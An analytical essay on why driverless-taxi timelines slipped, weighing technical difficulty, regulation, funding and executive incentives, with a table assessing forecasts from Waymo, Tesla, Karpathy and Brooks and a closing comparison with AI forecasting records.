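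Waymo's recent launches also show that lenient state rules don't guarantee a fast launch. In Dallas, according to Waymo, it took from February to August 2026 to go from the first public riders to a service open to everyone. In San Diego, under California's much stricter rules, the same step took about six weeks. The comparison doesn't show that strict rules are harmless, because Waymo had probably learned from its earlier launches and had to get approval for San Diego before the six weeks began.

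General Motors suspended Cruise's operations in late 2023 and closed the business in December 2024. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI in 2022. These decisions explain why some promised services will never arrive. But the owners withdrew after years of missed deadlines and, in Cruise's case, after a car had dragged a pedestrian, so the loss of funding was as much a result of the delays as a cause of them.

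Money explains more about the years after 2020, when the technology worked in one place but spread slowly. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, though the loss isn't Waymo's alone because the division contains other businesses. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Karpathy thinks Waymo had so few cars in 2025 because they were not yet economical, and few competitors could afford to expand on these terms.

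Executives have an incentive to announce early dates because doing so attracts investors, engineers and customers at once, while any consequences of being wrong come years later, if at all. Brooks says that many people paid Tesla for software because they expected their own cars to earn money as robotaxis. In 2024, Tesla announced that the service would use a specially built vehicle instead. It is hard to tell whether a wrong prediction came from this incentive or from sincere error. Karpathy had nothing to sell when he took his ride in 2014, and he also thought the product was close.

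The technical explanation fits the evidence best for the period before the first service. It applies to all the companies, including well-funded ones in lenient states, and it explains why people with no reason to exaggerate were also optimistic. Incentives explain why companies published optimistic dates so confidently, and why Tesla kept doing so after missing them for a decade.

### Current forecasts and who makes them

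| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | Expansion into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo | Was announcing a $16 billion investment |
| Tesla, October 2026 | Cybercabs may reach private buyers by the end of 2026 | Sells the car |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Driverless cars at full scale are not near, and Tesla's approach will spread further than Waymo's | Former head of Tesla's programme |
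| Brooks, January 2026 | Fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest US cities will have driverless taxis before 2028 | Has a public reputation as a sceptic to defend |

Waymo will probably miss its target. It had added about nine US cities by the end of October, and nearly all of the rest would have to open in the last two months of the year. The miss would still be far smaller than those of the 2010s, and the company beat the more modest plan for five new cities that Brooks recorded in January. Hong says Waymo lists 15 more American cities as next, without dates.

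Tesla's forecast could come true without bringing a private driverless car any closer. According to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026), buyers might receive a Cybercab this year but would not be able to use it. Tesla would first have to let the car drive itself outside the company's own service. Tesla's plan to start Cybercab service in Miami on 10 December is a better test, because the result will be clear within days.

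Karpathy has a very demanding definition of self-driving at scale, which is that people no longer need a driving licence. That is close to requiring a car that can go anywhere, so someone could expect robotaxis in most large American cities by 2030 without disagreeing with him.

Brooks's prediction about 50 cities is likely to hold. Waymo was in 15 cities at the end of October 2026. To reach 50, it would have to open in 35 more within 14 months, all of them among the 100 biggest. That is two and a half cities a month, compared with about one a month in 2026. Tesla and Zoox could add some of the missing cities, but they are starting from very few.

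The record of driverless cars doesn't show that AI forecasts are generally too optimistic. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasts from the previous 18 months had underestimated progress, and only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. However, Todd scored mainly benchmarks and revenue over a short period, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for several benchmarks were close to the results. Robotaxis are also harder to deploy than AI models, because a robotaxi company has to buy, clean and charge every car, and would have to stop service almost immediately if one trip in twenty failed. A model can pass a benchmark while failing one question in twenty, and a company can copy it to millions of users overnight.
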